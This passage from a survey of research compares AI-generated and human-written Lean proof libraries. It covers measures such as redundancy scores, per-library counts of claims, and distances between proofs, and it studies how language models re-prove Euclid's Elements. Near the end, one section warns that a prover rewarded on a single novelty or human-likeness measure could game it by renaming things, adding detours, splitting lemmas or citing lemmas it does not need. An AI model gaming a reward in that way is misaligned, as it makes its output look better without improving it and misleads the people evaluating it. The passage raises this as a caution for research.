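An author who needs the same fact in several proofs will usually make it a separate lemma. The scores so far don't count this reuse across proofs, so Aryal repeated the measurement, counting a project's own lemmas as the claims and each citation of a lemma as a use. In the first 67 OpenAI projects, lemmas seemed to save more length than they did in Mathlib. With all 94 projects that had enough proofs to compare, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

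Pasting in every local lemma would make the median project about 2.1 times larger in Mathlib and 2.8 times larger in OpenAI's library. The numbers still differ in the same direction as they did at first, and a larger sample could settle the question. The size of the savings matters more for the main result. Claims inside proofs save around 2% on average in both libraries, while separate lemmas save half or more of a typical project. OpenAI's proofs save less than Mathlib's through claims inside proofs, which have the smaller effect on total length, and there is no good evidence that they save less through separate lemmas.

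### Checking the program against theorems

Claude Code wrote the software, so a hidden mistake was a serious possibility. Some of the quantities have to obey mathematical laws, and Aryal used these to test the program. For instance, eliminating claims can copy a step at most as many times as the product of the uses of the claims around it. It follows that

κ ≤ Σ log₂(uses),

summed over the claims in the proof. In the 46-node example the limit is log₂3 + log₂1 = 1.585, and κ is 0.383. Every proof in every collection passed. The test is a lenient one, because the limit ignores the sizes of the copied pieces, and κ in Mathlib is typically only 18% of it.

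Another test, which was harder to pass, was whether eliminating claims produces new cuts only where expected. Eliminating a claim that is itself an implication can produce a new cut, and chains of these new cuts cause the explosive growth in Boolos's example. Claims that contain no implication can't produce new cuts. Aryal gives each claim a rank, which is zero if the claim contains no implication and higher the more deeply implications nest on its left side. New cuts should therefore appear only where the original proof had a claim of rank one or more.

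When Aryal first ran this check, it failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs in which new cuts appeared. The law is a theorem, so the program had to be wrong. It had computed ranks from each formula as written, without expanding definitions. For example, "s is a subset of t" shows no implication, but by definition it means that if x is in s, then x is in t. The program had also missed some claims hidden behind substitutions of data, such as numbers. Correcting both errors left five exceptions, four in Mathlib and one in the IMO collection. Aryal examined these by hand and found that the program had still assigned rank zero to a claim of rank one in each. After final corrections, the law held in every case, including all 1,100 in Mathlib and 492 in OpenAI's library.

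Aryal also checked the program against hand-calculated values for small theorems, and computed the proofs' sizes without intermediate claims in two separate ways. The two results agreed for 98.5% of Mathlib's proofs and differed only where new cuts appear, which one method reduces further and the other leaves in place.

These checks make it likely that the program counts what Aryal defined. Someone else can also run the same tests on another version of Lean to find out whether the program still works.

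### What a claim used once is for

About three quarters of the claims in Mathlib are linear, so by this measure they waste space, but the people who wrote and reviewed them probably had other reasons for including them. "We first show that the map is injective" helps the reader of a paper even if the argument needs injectivity only once. In the group theory proof that ImProver rewrote, both of the new claims are linear. They raise both the redundancy and the declarative score, which ImProver uses as a stand-in for readability. At least one of these scores must be wrong about that proof, and Aryal's scores can't be used to tell which, because they are calculated without any input from readers.

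Linear claims may also help whoever is writing the proof. Stating `have h : a = b := by omega` gives automation a small goal to prove, and if that fails, the error message points to one line. Training that rewards only correctness would encourage this habit, which could explain high redundancy. But a prover could also have learned the habit from mathematicians' prose, which is full of facts stated once and used once.

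The realised share has a different limitation, because it counts only identical subproofs as repetition. Suppose a proof establishes the same inequality for a, then b, then c, with the same five steps each time. A mathematician would prove it once for every x. Because the three subproofs contain different letters, the program finds nothing to share, and the proof is not penalised for missing the general lemma. Noticing that one general statement covers several cases is a much better candidate for absorbed human reasoning than avoiding exact repetition, which a text editor could help with.

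Logicians call the automatic search for such lemmas cut introduction. Many proofs produced by automated theorem provers contain no lemmas, and in *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction*, Leitsch and Lettmann (2016) look for general lemmas that would compress these proofs. They focus on lemmas of the form "for every x there is a y", which are more expressive than lemmas that only say "for every x". Nobody has measured missing lemmas of this kind across a collection as large as OpenAI's.

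General claims in Mathlib may serve a purpose other than shortening proofs. Proofs with a shared claim of rank one or more, such as a local lemma of the form "if A then B" applied in several places, have 0.50 to 0.59 bits of compression available on average, compared with 0.74 for proofs whose shared claims all have rank zero. Aryal suggests that people write the implications for abstraction. If so, a proof could improve in the way that mathematicians care about while its compression scores stayed the same or got worse.

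## Six Lean libraries compared with Mathlib: the Lean Census

Aryal's scores mostly describe the inside of individual proofs, which people who build on a library seldom read because they only need to find a lemma and cite it. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, November 2026) compares six libraries with Mathlib from the point of view of such a user, by counting simple features of the code. If people and AI systems structure their code alike, the counts should have similar distributions.

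### The libraries and the counts

Two of the six libraries, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics), count as human-written because people review every contribution. The other four are AI-generated. Tau Ceti is a general mathematics library, FormalFrontier is a collection of 44 libraries based on textbooks and research papers, CSLib Frontier builds on CSLib, and Atlas comes from Meta. Asher and Pellegrino left out projects that aim at a single theorem, such as the Carleson project.

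These are the main counts:

- intermediate claims per theorem, which include every `have` and every `suffices` (a tactic that states a claim, shows that the goal follows from it, and leaves the claim to prove);
- proof length, in tokens of source code;
- the share of declarations that are instances;
- the share of declarations that are private, meaning that no other file can use them;
- the share of theorems with three or more explicit arguments;
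- uses, which is how many other declarations in the same library refer to a given one.

An instance registers a general fact, for example that the integers form a ring, so that Lean can apply every theorem about rings to the integers automatically. An explicit argument is one the user has to supply. `Nat.le_trans hab hbc` has two, the hypotheses `hab` and `hbc`, from which Lean works out the three numbers. If the numbers were explicit too, users would have to write `Nat.le_trans a b c hab hbc`.

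Most of these counts concern reuse. Other proofs can cite a separate lemma, unless it is private, but they can't use a fact proved with `have`. Asher and Pellegrino therefore take a claim rate well above that of human-written code as a sign that some of these facts could have been lemmas, though they accept that others belong inside the proof.

The Lean Census also treats each of Mathlib's 26 top-level areas as a separate library, to see how much the counts vary in human-written code.

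### What separates the two groups

| Library | Thousands of lines | Claims per theorem | Theorems with a claim | Instances | Private | Three or more explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2,358 | 0.21 | 10% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib | 49 | 0.31 | 15% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib | 207 | 0.64 | 21% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier | 713 | 0.81 | 25% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
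| Tau Ceti | 6,500 | 0.89 | 30% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| CSLib Frontier | 1,836 | 1.61 | 37% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas | 1,805 | 3.22 | 49% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |
| Lowest and highest of Mathlib's areas | – | 0.03 to 0.52 | 2% to 23% | 2.2% to 27.4% | 0% to 6.9% | 7% to 37% |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | – | 0.89 | 31% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 19% |

The AI-generated libraries have 0.81 to 3.22 claims per theorem, and the human-written ones, including Mathlib, have 0.21 to 0.64. The median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. The two groups also don't overlap on instances, private declarations or explicit arguments. Many theorems contribute to the gap in claims, not just a few enormous proofs. Nearly one in five Atlas theorems has at least five claims, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib.

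With only seven libraries, some counts could completely separate the human-written libraries from the machine-generated ones by luck. A count unrelated to authorship would still put the three human-written libraries together at one end of the ranking 2 times in 35. Asher and Pellegrino computed several dozen counts and reported those they found most illustrative, so chance alone should produce a couple of separations. They found five among the main counts, although two of these, claims and proof length, are closely related.

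Subject matter is a bigger problem, because the comparison between libraries doesn't control for it. Claims per theorem vary seventeenfold across Mathlib's own areas. PhysLib, at 0.64, is above that whole range even though people review all of it, and it is closer to FormalFrontier than to Mathlib. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti are within the range of Mathlib's areas on instances. Private declarations and explicit arguments are the only measures on which all four AI-generated libraries are outside the range and both human-written ones are inside it.

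CSLib and CSLib Frontier at least cover the same subject. The median proof is 12 tokens long in CSLib and 34 in CSLib Frontier, and the claim rate is about five times as high in CSLib Frontier. But CSLib Frontier is far larger and has a different aim, so authorship isn't the only difference between them.

Reuse doesn't separate the human-written libraries from the machine-generated ones. Declarations used exactly once in their own library make up 31% of the text in Mathlib, 36% in CSLib and 43% in PhysLib. FormalFrontier (37%) and Tau Ceti (42%) fall within this human range. CSLib Frontier (51%) and Atlas (61%) are higher because they contain long chains of lemmas, each used only to prove the next.

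Asher and Pellegrino also tried a text score much like Aryal's, using a model trained on Mathlib to predict each token from the two before it. CSLib averaged 9.8 bits per token, higher than all four AI-generated libraries, and PhysLib scored higher than three of the four. They left the score out of their main results because it mainly measures vocabulary.

The counts seem reliable. Mathlib's figures barely change between the versions that the six libraries depend on, and the libraries rank in the same order whether claims are counted in the source text or in the proofs after Lean has processed them.

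### Mathlib's own one-off proofs

Mathlib's archived one-off proofs, which include olympiad solutions and counterexamples, have 0.89 claims per theorem, more than four times Mathlib's rate and the same as Tau Ceti's. The share of theorems with at least one claim is also almost the same, at 31% and 30%, so counting claims doesn't distinguish Tau Ceti from these proofs.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the archive's figure. In *IMO problems*, a chat thread by Hernández, Testa and colleagues (2024), Joseph Myers explained that the archive's olympiad solutions are meant to be good examples of idiomatic Lean, and that anything more generally useful should be moved into lemmas in Mathlib. The claims that remain in the archive are presumably those that no other proof needs. If so, a high claim rate doesn't necessarily mean that lemmas are missing, which weakens the main reason for counting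 claims.

The AI-generated libraries might therefore have so many claims because they were built to prove particular theorems. If so, claims should be concentrated in theorems that nothing else in the library uses. Asher and Pellegrino found the opposite in every library. In Atlas, theorems that other declarations use have 3.47 claims on average and the rest have 2.17. In Mathlib the figures are 0.28 and 0.09. Asher and Pellegrino conclude that the libraries' different purposes don't explain why the AI-generated ones have more claims.

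That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the archive, which they take as evidence that purpose does shape proof structure. The test is also weaker than it looks, because an author working toward one theorem may write supporting lemmas only for that theorem, and those lemmas would count as used however many claims they contained. Atlas uses a large amount of its text exactly once, which suggests that something like this happened there.

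Tau Ceti's claim rate is harder to explain by purpose. It matches that of a collection of one-off proofs, but according to Tau Ceti's own description, its maintainers want a library built for reuse and generality. AI systems write and review all of the code, following roadmaps and review criteria that people control. The criteria include reuse, generality and proof quality. Perhaps the criteria have had little effect on how the proofs are written internally, or the AI systems may write this way whatever the aim. Differences in subject could also contribute.

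Purpose doesn't explain the design choices, because the one-off proofs resemble the human-written libraries, and differ from all four AI-generated ones, in their use of instances, private declarations and explicit arguments. This is better evidence than the claim rate that authorship has an effect, but it doesn't help much in determining whether provers have absorbed human reasoning. Mathematicians writing on paper don't register instances or decide which arguments Lean should infer, so a prover could learn these habits only from Lean itself.

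A large share of private declarations isn't clearly a fault, either. Software engineers have long advised hiding a module's inner workings behind a small interface, and Asher and Pellegrino cite this advice with approval. Private names also can't clash with names in other files, which is convenient when many AI agents add files at once. The share may reflect how developers organise the work more than how the provers reason.

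### Whether the counts respond to refactoring

Asher and Pellegrino say they haven't tested whether their statistics respond to refactoring as they should, but they describe two tests. When a project moves material into Mathlib, the material's statistics should become closer to Mathlib's. If someone pastes the lemmas from an area of Mathlib back into the proofs that use them, that area's statistics should move away from Mathlib's.

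Some refactoring would certainly lower the claim rate, perhaps too easily. For example, 100 theorems that contain 80 claims have a rate of 0.80. Turning half of the claims into separate lemmas leaves 40 claims among 140 theorems, a rate of 0.29, which is lower than CSLib's. The argument hasn't changed, and if no other proof cites the new lemmas, the library is no more useful. The only sign of this would be 40 more declarations that the library uses exactly once.

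Aspinall and Kaliszyk (2016), in *Towards Formal Proof Metrics*, measured the effect of a real refactoring. They adapted six metrics from software engineering to formal proofs and computed them for large libraries in HOL Light, Isabelle and Mizar, another proof assistant. One metric is the lack of cohesion in a file of theorems. For each pair of theorems s and t, it compares the sets F(s) and F(t) of concepts that their statements mention:

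lack of cohesion = 1 − average of |F(s) ∩ F(t)| / |F(s) ∪ F(t)|.

A file whose theorems all concern the same few concepts scores close to 0, and a file of unrelated theorems scores close to 1.

In December 2011 John Harrison, the creator of HOL Light, moved the material on suprema and infima out of a miscellaneous file. He put most of it in the file on sets and three related facts in the file on real numbers. The average score of the three files got slightly worse, rising from 81.3% to 82.1%, because the theorems left in the miscellaneous file had less in common. Aspinall and Kaliszyk calculated that putting the moved material in its own file would have lowered the average to 74.0%. Either Harrison missed a better arrangement or he had reasons the metric doesn't capture, and which is true can't be determined from the scores alone. Aspinall and Kaliszyk admit that it is hard to show that such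 metrics measure anything.

### Walls of `have`

Damiano Testa, of the University of Warwick, has compiled a list of what he sees as symptoms of AI-written Lean. The list is in PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-generated proofs, and includes:

- "walls of `have`", meaning long runs of intermediate claims;
- tactics nested inside other tactics, such as an `exact` that contains `by exact`;
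- single proofs that run to hundreds or thousands of lines;
- separate definitions for trivial concepts, which Tan also complained about.

Testa notes that such code isn't necessarily bad. The guidelines are meant to give measurable symptoms where possible, and they suggest penalising long proofs so that provers split off more lemmas.

The complaint about `have` is really about the direction of the argument. The proof of a ≤ c + 1 that first states a ≤ c works forward, from the hypotheses to the goal. A backward proof uses the same two lemmas in the opposite order:

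```lean
example (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  apply Nat.le_succ_of_le
  exact Nat.le_trans hab hbc
```

Here `apply` reduces the goal to a ≤ c, and the last line proves it. The proof term is the same as the one-line version's, so it contains no intermediate claim.

*Maintaining a Large Formalization Project* (Testa, 2026) gives several reasons for preferring the backward style. A wall of claims fills the context (the list of facts available at that point in the proof) with facts that the proof uses only once. It also hides how the facts depend on each other and which would make useful lemmas. A backward proof forms a tree of goals, and each branch is a candidate lemma. Extra facts can also slow down tactics such as `nlinarith`, which multiplies known inequalities in pairs.

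Testa also explains the walls of `have` as direct translations of proofs on paper, which often start from the hypotheses and collect facts until the conclusion follows. If that is right, AI provers picked up this human habit from mathematical prose, not from Mathlib. The rival explanation is that training rewards only correctness. Running the same prover with and without an informal proof to translate could help decide between them. More claims in the translated proofs would support Testa's explanation.

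The claim rate in *Lean Census* is only an approximate measure of these walls, because it counts `suffices`, a backward step, as a claim but doesn't count the goals that `apply` creates. A prover that followed Testa's advice could lower its claim rate without producing any new lemmas.

### A reader's virtue and a library user's fault

Ahuja and colleagues use ImProver's declarative score as a stand-in for readability, and a higher share of `have` steps raises that score. Asher and Pellegrino found 12 to 21 claims per hundred tactic steps in the AI-generated libraries, and 6 to 8 in the human-written ones. Their count differs from ImProver's because it includes `suffices` and claims without a written statement, but ImProver's score would probably still rank all four AI-generated libraries above Mathlib. By contrast, Aryal's redundancy score counts any claim that a proof uses only once as redundant.

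Ahuja and colleagues are concerned with whether a person can follow the argument. The forward proof of a ≤ c + 1 states the intermediate fact a ≤ c. The backward proof leaves it out, so a reader has to work out what `apply` left to prove or open the file in Lean to see it. Aspinall and Kaliszyk also think that proofs that state their intermediate facts are easier to read in many cases, and that proofs that only transform the goal are easier to write.

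Readers may also want the claims because intermediate facts on the page give them grounds to believe the theorem without simply trusting the machine. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023), a report on the ALEXANDRIA project, argues that a proof has to convince mathematicians as well as computers. The project used Isabelle, whose structured proof style consists largely of stated facts, and the report says that most proofs people can write fit this style easily. Isabelle users can treat the number of such facts as a neutral description. *IsaGraphLib* (2026), on verified graph algorithms, uses the average number of `have` and similar steps in a structured proof only to measure how finely the proof is divided.

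Testa, like Asher and Pellegrino, is thinking of the people and programs that will later build on the library. They search for a lemma, read its statement and cite it, so they can't use an intermediate claim inside someone else's proof. This matters to Testa because of a possible formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups. Testa estimates that the proof fills roughly 10,000 to 20,000 pages, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for all the mathematics in Mathlib. AI systems would have to build on lemmas that other AI systems wrote, and the only evidence that they can build on a library comes from work based on Mathlib.

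Turning a claim into a named lemma can satisfy both library users, who can cite it, and readers, who can still see its statement, though elsewhere in the file. This works less well for claims tied to one situation. In the group theory proof that ImProver rewrote, the claim that a map is injective is about the theorem's particular subgroups H and K. A separate lemma would have to repeat the hypotheses about them, and perhaps only one proof would ever cite it.

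A better count, which Asher and Pellegrino suggest but haven't computed, would include only claims whose statements don't depend on the local context, so that each could stand alone as a lemma. If a library has many such claims, its users probably lack access to useful facts. The count would leave out claims like the one about H and K, so authors could keep them for the reader's benefit without making their library look worse.

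## Lemma choice and whether two proofs make the same argument

Two completely different arguments could produce the same counts in *Lean Census* if they had similar layouts. Comparing the arguments themselves helps show whether a prover has adopted human ways of proving things. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tests ways of measuring how much two proofs of the same theorem differ.

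Logicians have mostly looked for a yes-or-no answer. One classical criterion counts two proofs as the same if they become identical once someone removes every detour from both. Nikolaou wants a distance, so that two proofs can be close without being the same. He tried 19 measures on five proofs in a small proof checker built for the purpose, then 18 measures on 19 proofs of three theorems in Lean. (Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested candidate measures and wrote the code under his direction.)

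### Five proofs that there are infinitely many primes

Each proof supposes that some finite set S contains all the primes, and derives a contradiction.

- **Euclid.** Multiply the members of S together and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result is in S, so it divides the product. It also divides the product plus 1, so it divides 1, which is impossible.
- **Euclid reworded.** First prove a lemma, that every finite set of primes misses a prime, and then apply it to S.
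- **Euclid in finer steps.** This is Euclid's proof with one step spelled out. A member q of S divides the product because the product is q times the product of the others.
- **Goldbach.** No two of the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257, …, which have the form 2^(2^i) + 1, share a prime factor. If S has k members, take k + 1 of these numbers. Their smallest prime factors are all in S, so two of them must coincide.
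- **Furstenberg.** This proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that studies open and closed sets.

Conrad, in *The “Topological” Proof of the Infinitude of Primes*, explains how little topology Furstenberg's proof needs. Call a set of integers open if, for each member a, it contains a whole progression …, a − m, a, a + m, a + 2m, …, so that a nonempty open set is infinite. The integers that a prime p doesn't divide form an open set, because adding multiples of p to such a number never makes it divisible by p. The intersection of finitely many open sets is also open. So if there were finitely many primes, the integers that no prime divides would form an open set. But those integers are just 1 and −1, and a nonempty open set can't be finite.

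Nikolaou classes both variants of Euclid's proof as the same argument as the original. He calls Goldbach's proof similar, since it also constructs numbers that must have new prime factors, and Furstenberg's very dissimilar. He chose proofs for the Lean study in the same way:

| Theorem | Base proof | Same argument | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are infinitely many primes | Euclid | Euclid reworded; Euclid in finer steps | Goldbach; Mathlib's own theorem, cited | Furstenberg; divergence of the sum of 1/p, cited |
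| √2 is irrational | descent using even and odd numbers | the same in two lemmas; finer steps | Tennenbaum's descent; counting factors of 2 | Mathlib's theorem about the real number √2, cited |
| 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 | induction | induction in Lean's more basic notation; finer steps | adding the sum to its own reversal | a sum of binomial coefficients; Faulhaber's formula, cited |

### Three ways to measure the distance

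Nikolaou reports each result as a similarity from 0 to 1, which is 1 minus the distance.

The source edit distance is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the text of one proof into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer proof. If a full lemma name counts as one token, `exact Nat.le_trans hab hbc` has four. Renaming its two hypotheses replaces two of them, so the distance is 0.5 although the proof is the same.

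The tree distance compares proof terms after normalisation. Nikolaou's program erases the names of hypotheses, inlines the proof's own auxiliary lemmas and eliminates its intermediate claims, but leaves Mathlib's lemmas unchanged. The versions of the a ≤ c + 1 proof with and without `have` are therefore at distance 0. For proofs that still differ, the program counts the nodes it must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, and divides by the total number of nodes in both trees. If each tree has four nodes and one needs a new label, the distance is 1/8.

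The third measure compares dependency closures. A proof's dependency closure contains all the library results and definitions on which it rests, directly or through other results. For closures A and B,

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one proof cites lemma P, whose own proof uses Q and R, and another cites lemma T, whose proof uses R. The closures are {P, Q, R} and {T, R}. They share one item out of four, so their similarity is 0.25, even though the proofs cite no lemma in common.

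In the small proof checker, Euclid's proof has a closure of 13 items. The other closures compare with it as follows:

| Proof | Items in closure | Shared with Euclid | In either closure | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid reworded | 13 | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Euclid in finer steps | 15 | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Goldbach | 17 | 9 | 21 | 0.43 |
| Furstenberg | 23 | 9 | 27 | 0.33 |

Nikolaou expected this order. But Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs have the same amount in common with Euclid's, and Furstenberg's ranks as more distant only because it needs more material of its own.

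### Results in Lean

These are the average similarities to the base proof over the three theorems. The last column gives the number of theorems whose averages are in the expected order.

| Measure | Same | Similar | Dissimilar | Finer steps | Theorems in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source edit | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Tree, before normalisation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1 |
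| Tree, normalised | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Library theorems used directly | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Dependency closure | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 3 |

The source text is a poor guide to whether two proofs make the same argument. For the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, the two versions of the induction proof have a source similarity of 0.12, while the proof by binomial coefficients scores 0.22.

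Proof terms are little better before normalisation, partly because of where Lean stores certificates. The base proof for √2 calls `nlinarith`, and its certificates sit inside the proof term, whereas in the version with two lemmas Lean stores them separately. The similarity between these two proofs is 0.04 before normalisation and 0.82 after it. Even then, none of the Lean proofs has the same normal form as its reworded version, because different tactics build differently shaped terms for the same step. The classical criterion would therefore count each proof and its reworded version as different proofs.

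Dependency closures do best overall. They are identical for each base proof and its reworded version, and on average they put similar proofs ahead of dissimilar ones for all three theorems. But the order holds for every individual proof only for √2. Furstenberg's proof scores 0.70, higher than the "similar" proof that cites Mathlib's theorem (0.66). For the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, the proof by binomial coefficients scores 0.75 and the "similar" proof by reversal only 0.57. The dissimilar proofs of the sum still average lower because the other one, which cites Faulhaber's formula, scores 0.24.

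High scores are also weaker evidence of a shared argument than they seem, because nearly all proofs in Mathlib share a lot of basic material. Nikolaou found an average closure similarity of 0.50 between proofs of different theorems, against 0.58 between proofs of the same theorem. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li and colleagues found that Lean inserts 74.2% of all dependencies automatically, so they don't appear in the source. The second most cited item in the library, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a famous result in number theory, isn't in the top hundred.

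Counting only the library theorems that a proof uses directly does not isolate the author's choices. The base proof for √2 uses 114 of them but has only 164 tokens of source text, so tactics must have supplied many of them. A list of the lemmas the author typed would be a better record of choice, although it would miss any lemma that the author expected `simp` to find.

### Citation, finer steps and disguised arguments

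A proof that cites a theorem can look unlike the argument that proves the theorem. Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a variant of Euclid's, using the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Yet the short proof that cites this theorem scores 0.66 against Euclid's proof, while Goldbach's proof scores 0.88.

The finer version of Euclid's proof also scores lower than Goldbach's, at 0.71. Nikolaou attributes this to a lemma in the finer version that brings in a different part of the library, but the sizes of the closures suggest another explanation. Euclid's proof depends on 5,435 constants (theorems, definitions and other named items) and the finer version on 3,920. For the similarity to be 0.71, nearly all of those 3,920 must also be in Euclid's closure. The finer version therefore adds only a few dozen constants, and most of the difference comes from about 1,550 that only the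 original needs. The same calculation shows that the closure of the short citing proof lies almost entirely inside Euclid's, and that Goldbach's contains almost all of Euclid's. The finer version and the short citing proof therefore score lower mainly because they need less of the library.

This also limits the measure's reliability, because an edit to a library proof far from the author's work can change a closure. For example, the proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p cites a Mathlib theorem that depends, through nine steps, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The proof isn't circular, since Mathlib proves the infinitude of primes by Euclid's method, but this "alternative" proof isn't independent of Euclid's. Nikolaou thinks the dependency is there for convenience, so a maintainer could probably remove it without touching the alternative proof.

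Another approach matches the steps of two arguments and allows one step to correspond to several. *ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) does this for proofs in ordinary language. A language model turns each proof into a map of claims and the dependencies between them, then proposes matches for a person to check. For two proofs of the infinitude of primes with the same outline, the program matched the lemmas, the theorems and their proofs. For two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality by different methods, its high-confidence matches covered only the shared definition and the theorem itself. Tsafrir and colleagues tried only four pairs and checked the matches themselves, so they have shown only that the method is feasible.

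Furstenberg's proof raises a harder problem, since it may make the same argument as Euclid's. Nikolaou's proof checker can run a proof as a program. Given a finite set that supposedly contains every prime, the program returns a prime that the set misses. For {2, 3, 5, 7}, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs both return 211, which is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 + 1, while Goldbach's returns 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs agreed on all 1,024 sets that Nikolaou tried. Measured by their output, these two proofs are the same and Goldbach's is different, which reverses the order he expected.

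Conrad explains the agreement. With finitely many primes, Furstenberg's open set contains 1 and therefore a progression 1, 1 + m, 1 + 2m, …, where m is the product of the primes. The second number, 1 + m, is the one Euclid uses. But any later number would work equally well, and when Nikolaou made the program use 1 + 2m, the agreement fell from all the sets to none. Baaz, Hetzl and colleagues (2008), in *CERES*, had already found something similar by eliminating the topological lemmas from a formal version of Furstenberg's proof. Their method can produce many different proofs, including Euclid's.

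Suppose a prover trained only on Euclid's proof produced Furstenberg's. The new proof would seem to contain a new idea if we compared lemmas, but not if we compared what the two proofs output when run as programs. We can't choose between these descriptions neutrally, because the choice depends on whether we count the topology as part of the argument or only as a way of presenting it. Nikolaou recommends reporting several measures side by side, but his Lean study can't include the output because Lean doesn't run proofs of theorems as programs.

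### An untested standard, and the risk of optimising for it

The measures are supposed to reproduce an order that is Nikolaou's own judgement. Most mathematicians would probably agree about the reworded Euclid proof, but some of the other labels are debatable. It isn't obvious that adding a sum to its own reversal is closer to induction than a sum of binomial coefficients is. If raters swapped those two labels, the dependency measure would get both proofs right.

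Nikolaou has proposed a survey to settle such questions but has not yet run it. For all 51 pairs of proofs of the same theorem, he has prepared a one-paragraph sketch of each proof. Mathematicians would rate each pair from 1 (the same proof) to 7 (completely different), which would show how far they agree with each other and how well each measure predicts their ratings. Because they would read sketches and not Lean code, the survey would test whether the measures reflect the ideas in the proofs, but not whether the Lean proofs are readable.

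Nikolaou also warns against using a single measure as a training target. If developers reward a prover for finding proofs unlike the known ones, it can earn the reward by renaming things when the measure depends on names, adding detours when it depends on layout, splitting lemmas when it depends on step size, or replacing a lemma with an equivalent from another area when it depends on vocabulary. Under a measure based on dependency closures, renaming earns nothing, but using finer steps still does. Spelling out one step of Euclid's proof would then earn a larger reward for novelty than Goldbach's proof. Nikolaou would count a proof as new only if it is new by several measures.

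The same risk applies to a reward for resembling human proofs. A prover could earn it by citing the lemmas that people cite, even when its argument doesn't need them.

### Euclid's *Elements*, proved again by language models

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied lemma choice on a larger scale, though in ordinary language rather than Lean. (This Li is not the author of the Mathlib study.) They had language models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proof, a model could cite only the definitions, Euclid's basic assumptions and earlier propositions, and had to list everything it used. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues compared the lists with the references in Thomas Heath's standard English translation, using the same overlap formula as Nikolaou.

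The lists from different Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 to each other and 0.37 to Heath's. Repeated runs of one model should be fairly alike, but the other two models were also generally closer to Opus than to Heath. Definitions and basic assumptions made up about 40% of Opus's and Fable's citations and 47.5% of GPT-6 Astra's, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this heavier use of definitions and assumptions "building from the ground up". For example, Euclid proves Proposition 18 of Book V from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof cites none of them and goes back to the definition of proportion.

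The models cited more of everything than Heath did, although the percentages make it look as if they avoided established results. Heath's text has 1,889 citations, about 1,640 of them to earlier propositions. An average Opus run has about 3,575, roughly 2,150 of them to earlier propositions. Citations of definitions and basic assumptions increased the most, from about 250 to 1,430.

Some of that increase probably arises because the models had to record everything they used, while Heath often leaves such things unstated. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the Opus proofs by how they differed from Heath's. It classified 68% as following the same path with more or less detail in the citations, and 27% as taking a different path. About 5% had exactly the same citations. Two of the authors checked 18 of the "different path" proofs and agreed with every label, though they found four borderline.

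Even on the different paths, an average of 47% of the citations found only in the AI proof were to things that Heath's proof relies on indirectly. In those cases the model may have been proving facts that Heath simply cites. Asher and Pellegrino compare this to proving facts inside a Lean proof instead of making them lemmas. Finer steps cause the same problem for Nikolaou, since the same argument can enter a chain of results at different points.

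There is some evidence for a real preference. When the models did cite propositions, they tended to cite earlier ones than Heath does. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. Putting the earlier theorems' statements in a separate table helped slightly, which suggests that some were not easy to consult in the original list. The share of basic citations stayed at 42% or more.

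The models were almost certainly trained on the *Elements* and still made different choices, so exposure to a human proof doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. But Heath's is one text in one ancient style. Without other human proofs of the same propositions, it isn't clear how much of the difference is between AI and people in general, rather than particular to Euclid.

### How much choice a Lean prover has

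Aryal found that wording mostly reflects Mathlib's conventions. Lemma choice should be better evidence that a model has absorbed human reasoning, at least when a theorem has several workable proofs.

The irrationality of √2, for example, can be proved by several different arguments. Suppose a² = 2b² for positive whole numbers a and b. The usual school proof shows that a and b are both even, halves them, and repeats this forever, which is impossible. Tennenbaum's proof replaces a and b with the smaller numbers 2b − a and a − b, which satisfy the same equation. A third proof uses the fact that a² has an even number of factors of 2, while 2b² has an odd number. In Nikolaou's Lean versions, the school proof takes 164 tokens and the factor-counting proof takes 51. If a prover kept using the longer school proof, the most likely reason would be that people usually teach it.

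Most choices in Lean are less free than this, because people have already decided which lemmas are available. According to *MathlibLemma* (2026), which describes a system for generating missing lemmas, a lemma needs more than a correct proof to enter Mathlib. It must not duplicate an existing result, and it needs the right level of generality, a consistent name, a suitable place and an acceptable proof style. A program that tried lemmas at random until Lean accepted the proof would still cite facts that people had selected and stated, so its proofs would share many dependencies with human proofs even if it had learned nothing from them.

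Search tools also affect lemma choice. *LeanSearch v2* (2026), on finding relevant lemmas, points out that a prover without good search must repeatedly prove its own local versions of lemmas already in Mathlib. Such a prover would seem to build from the ground up, as the models did with the *Elements*, only because it couldn't find the lemmas. A better search tool would make its lemma choice look more human without changing how it reasons.

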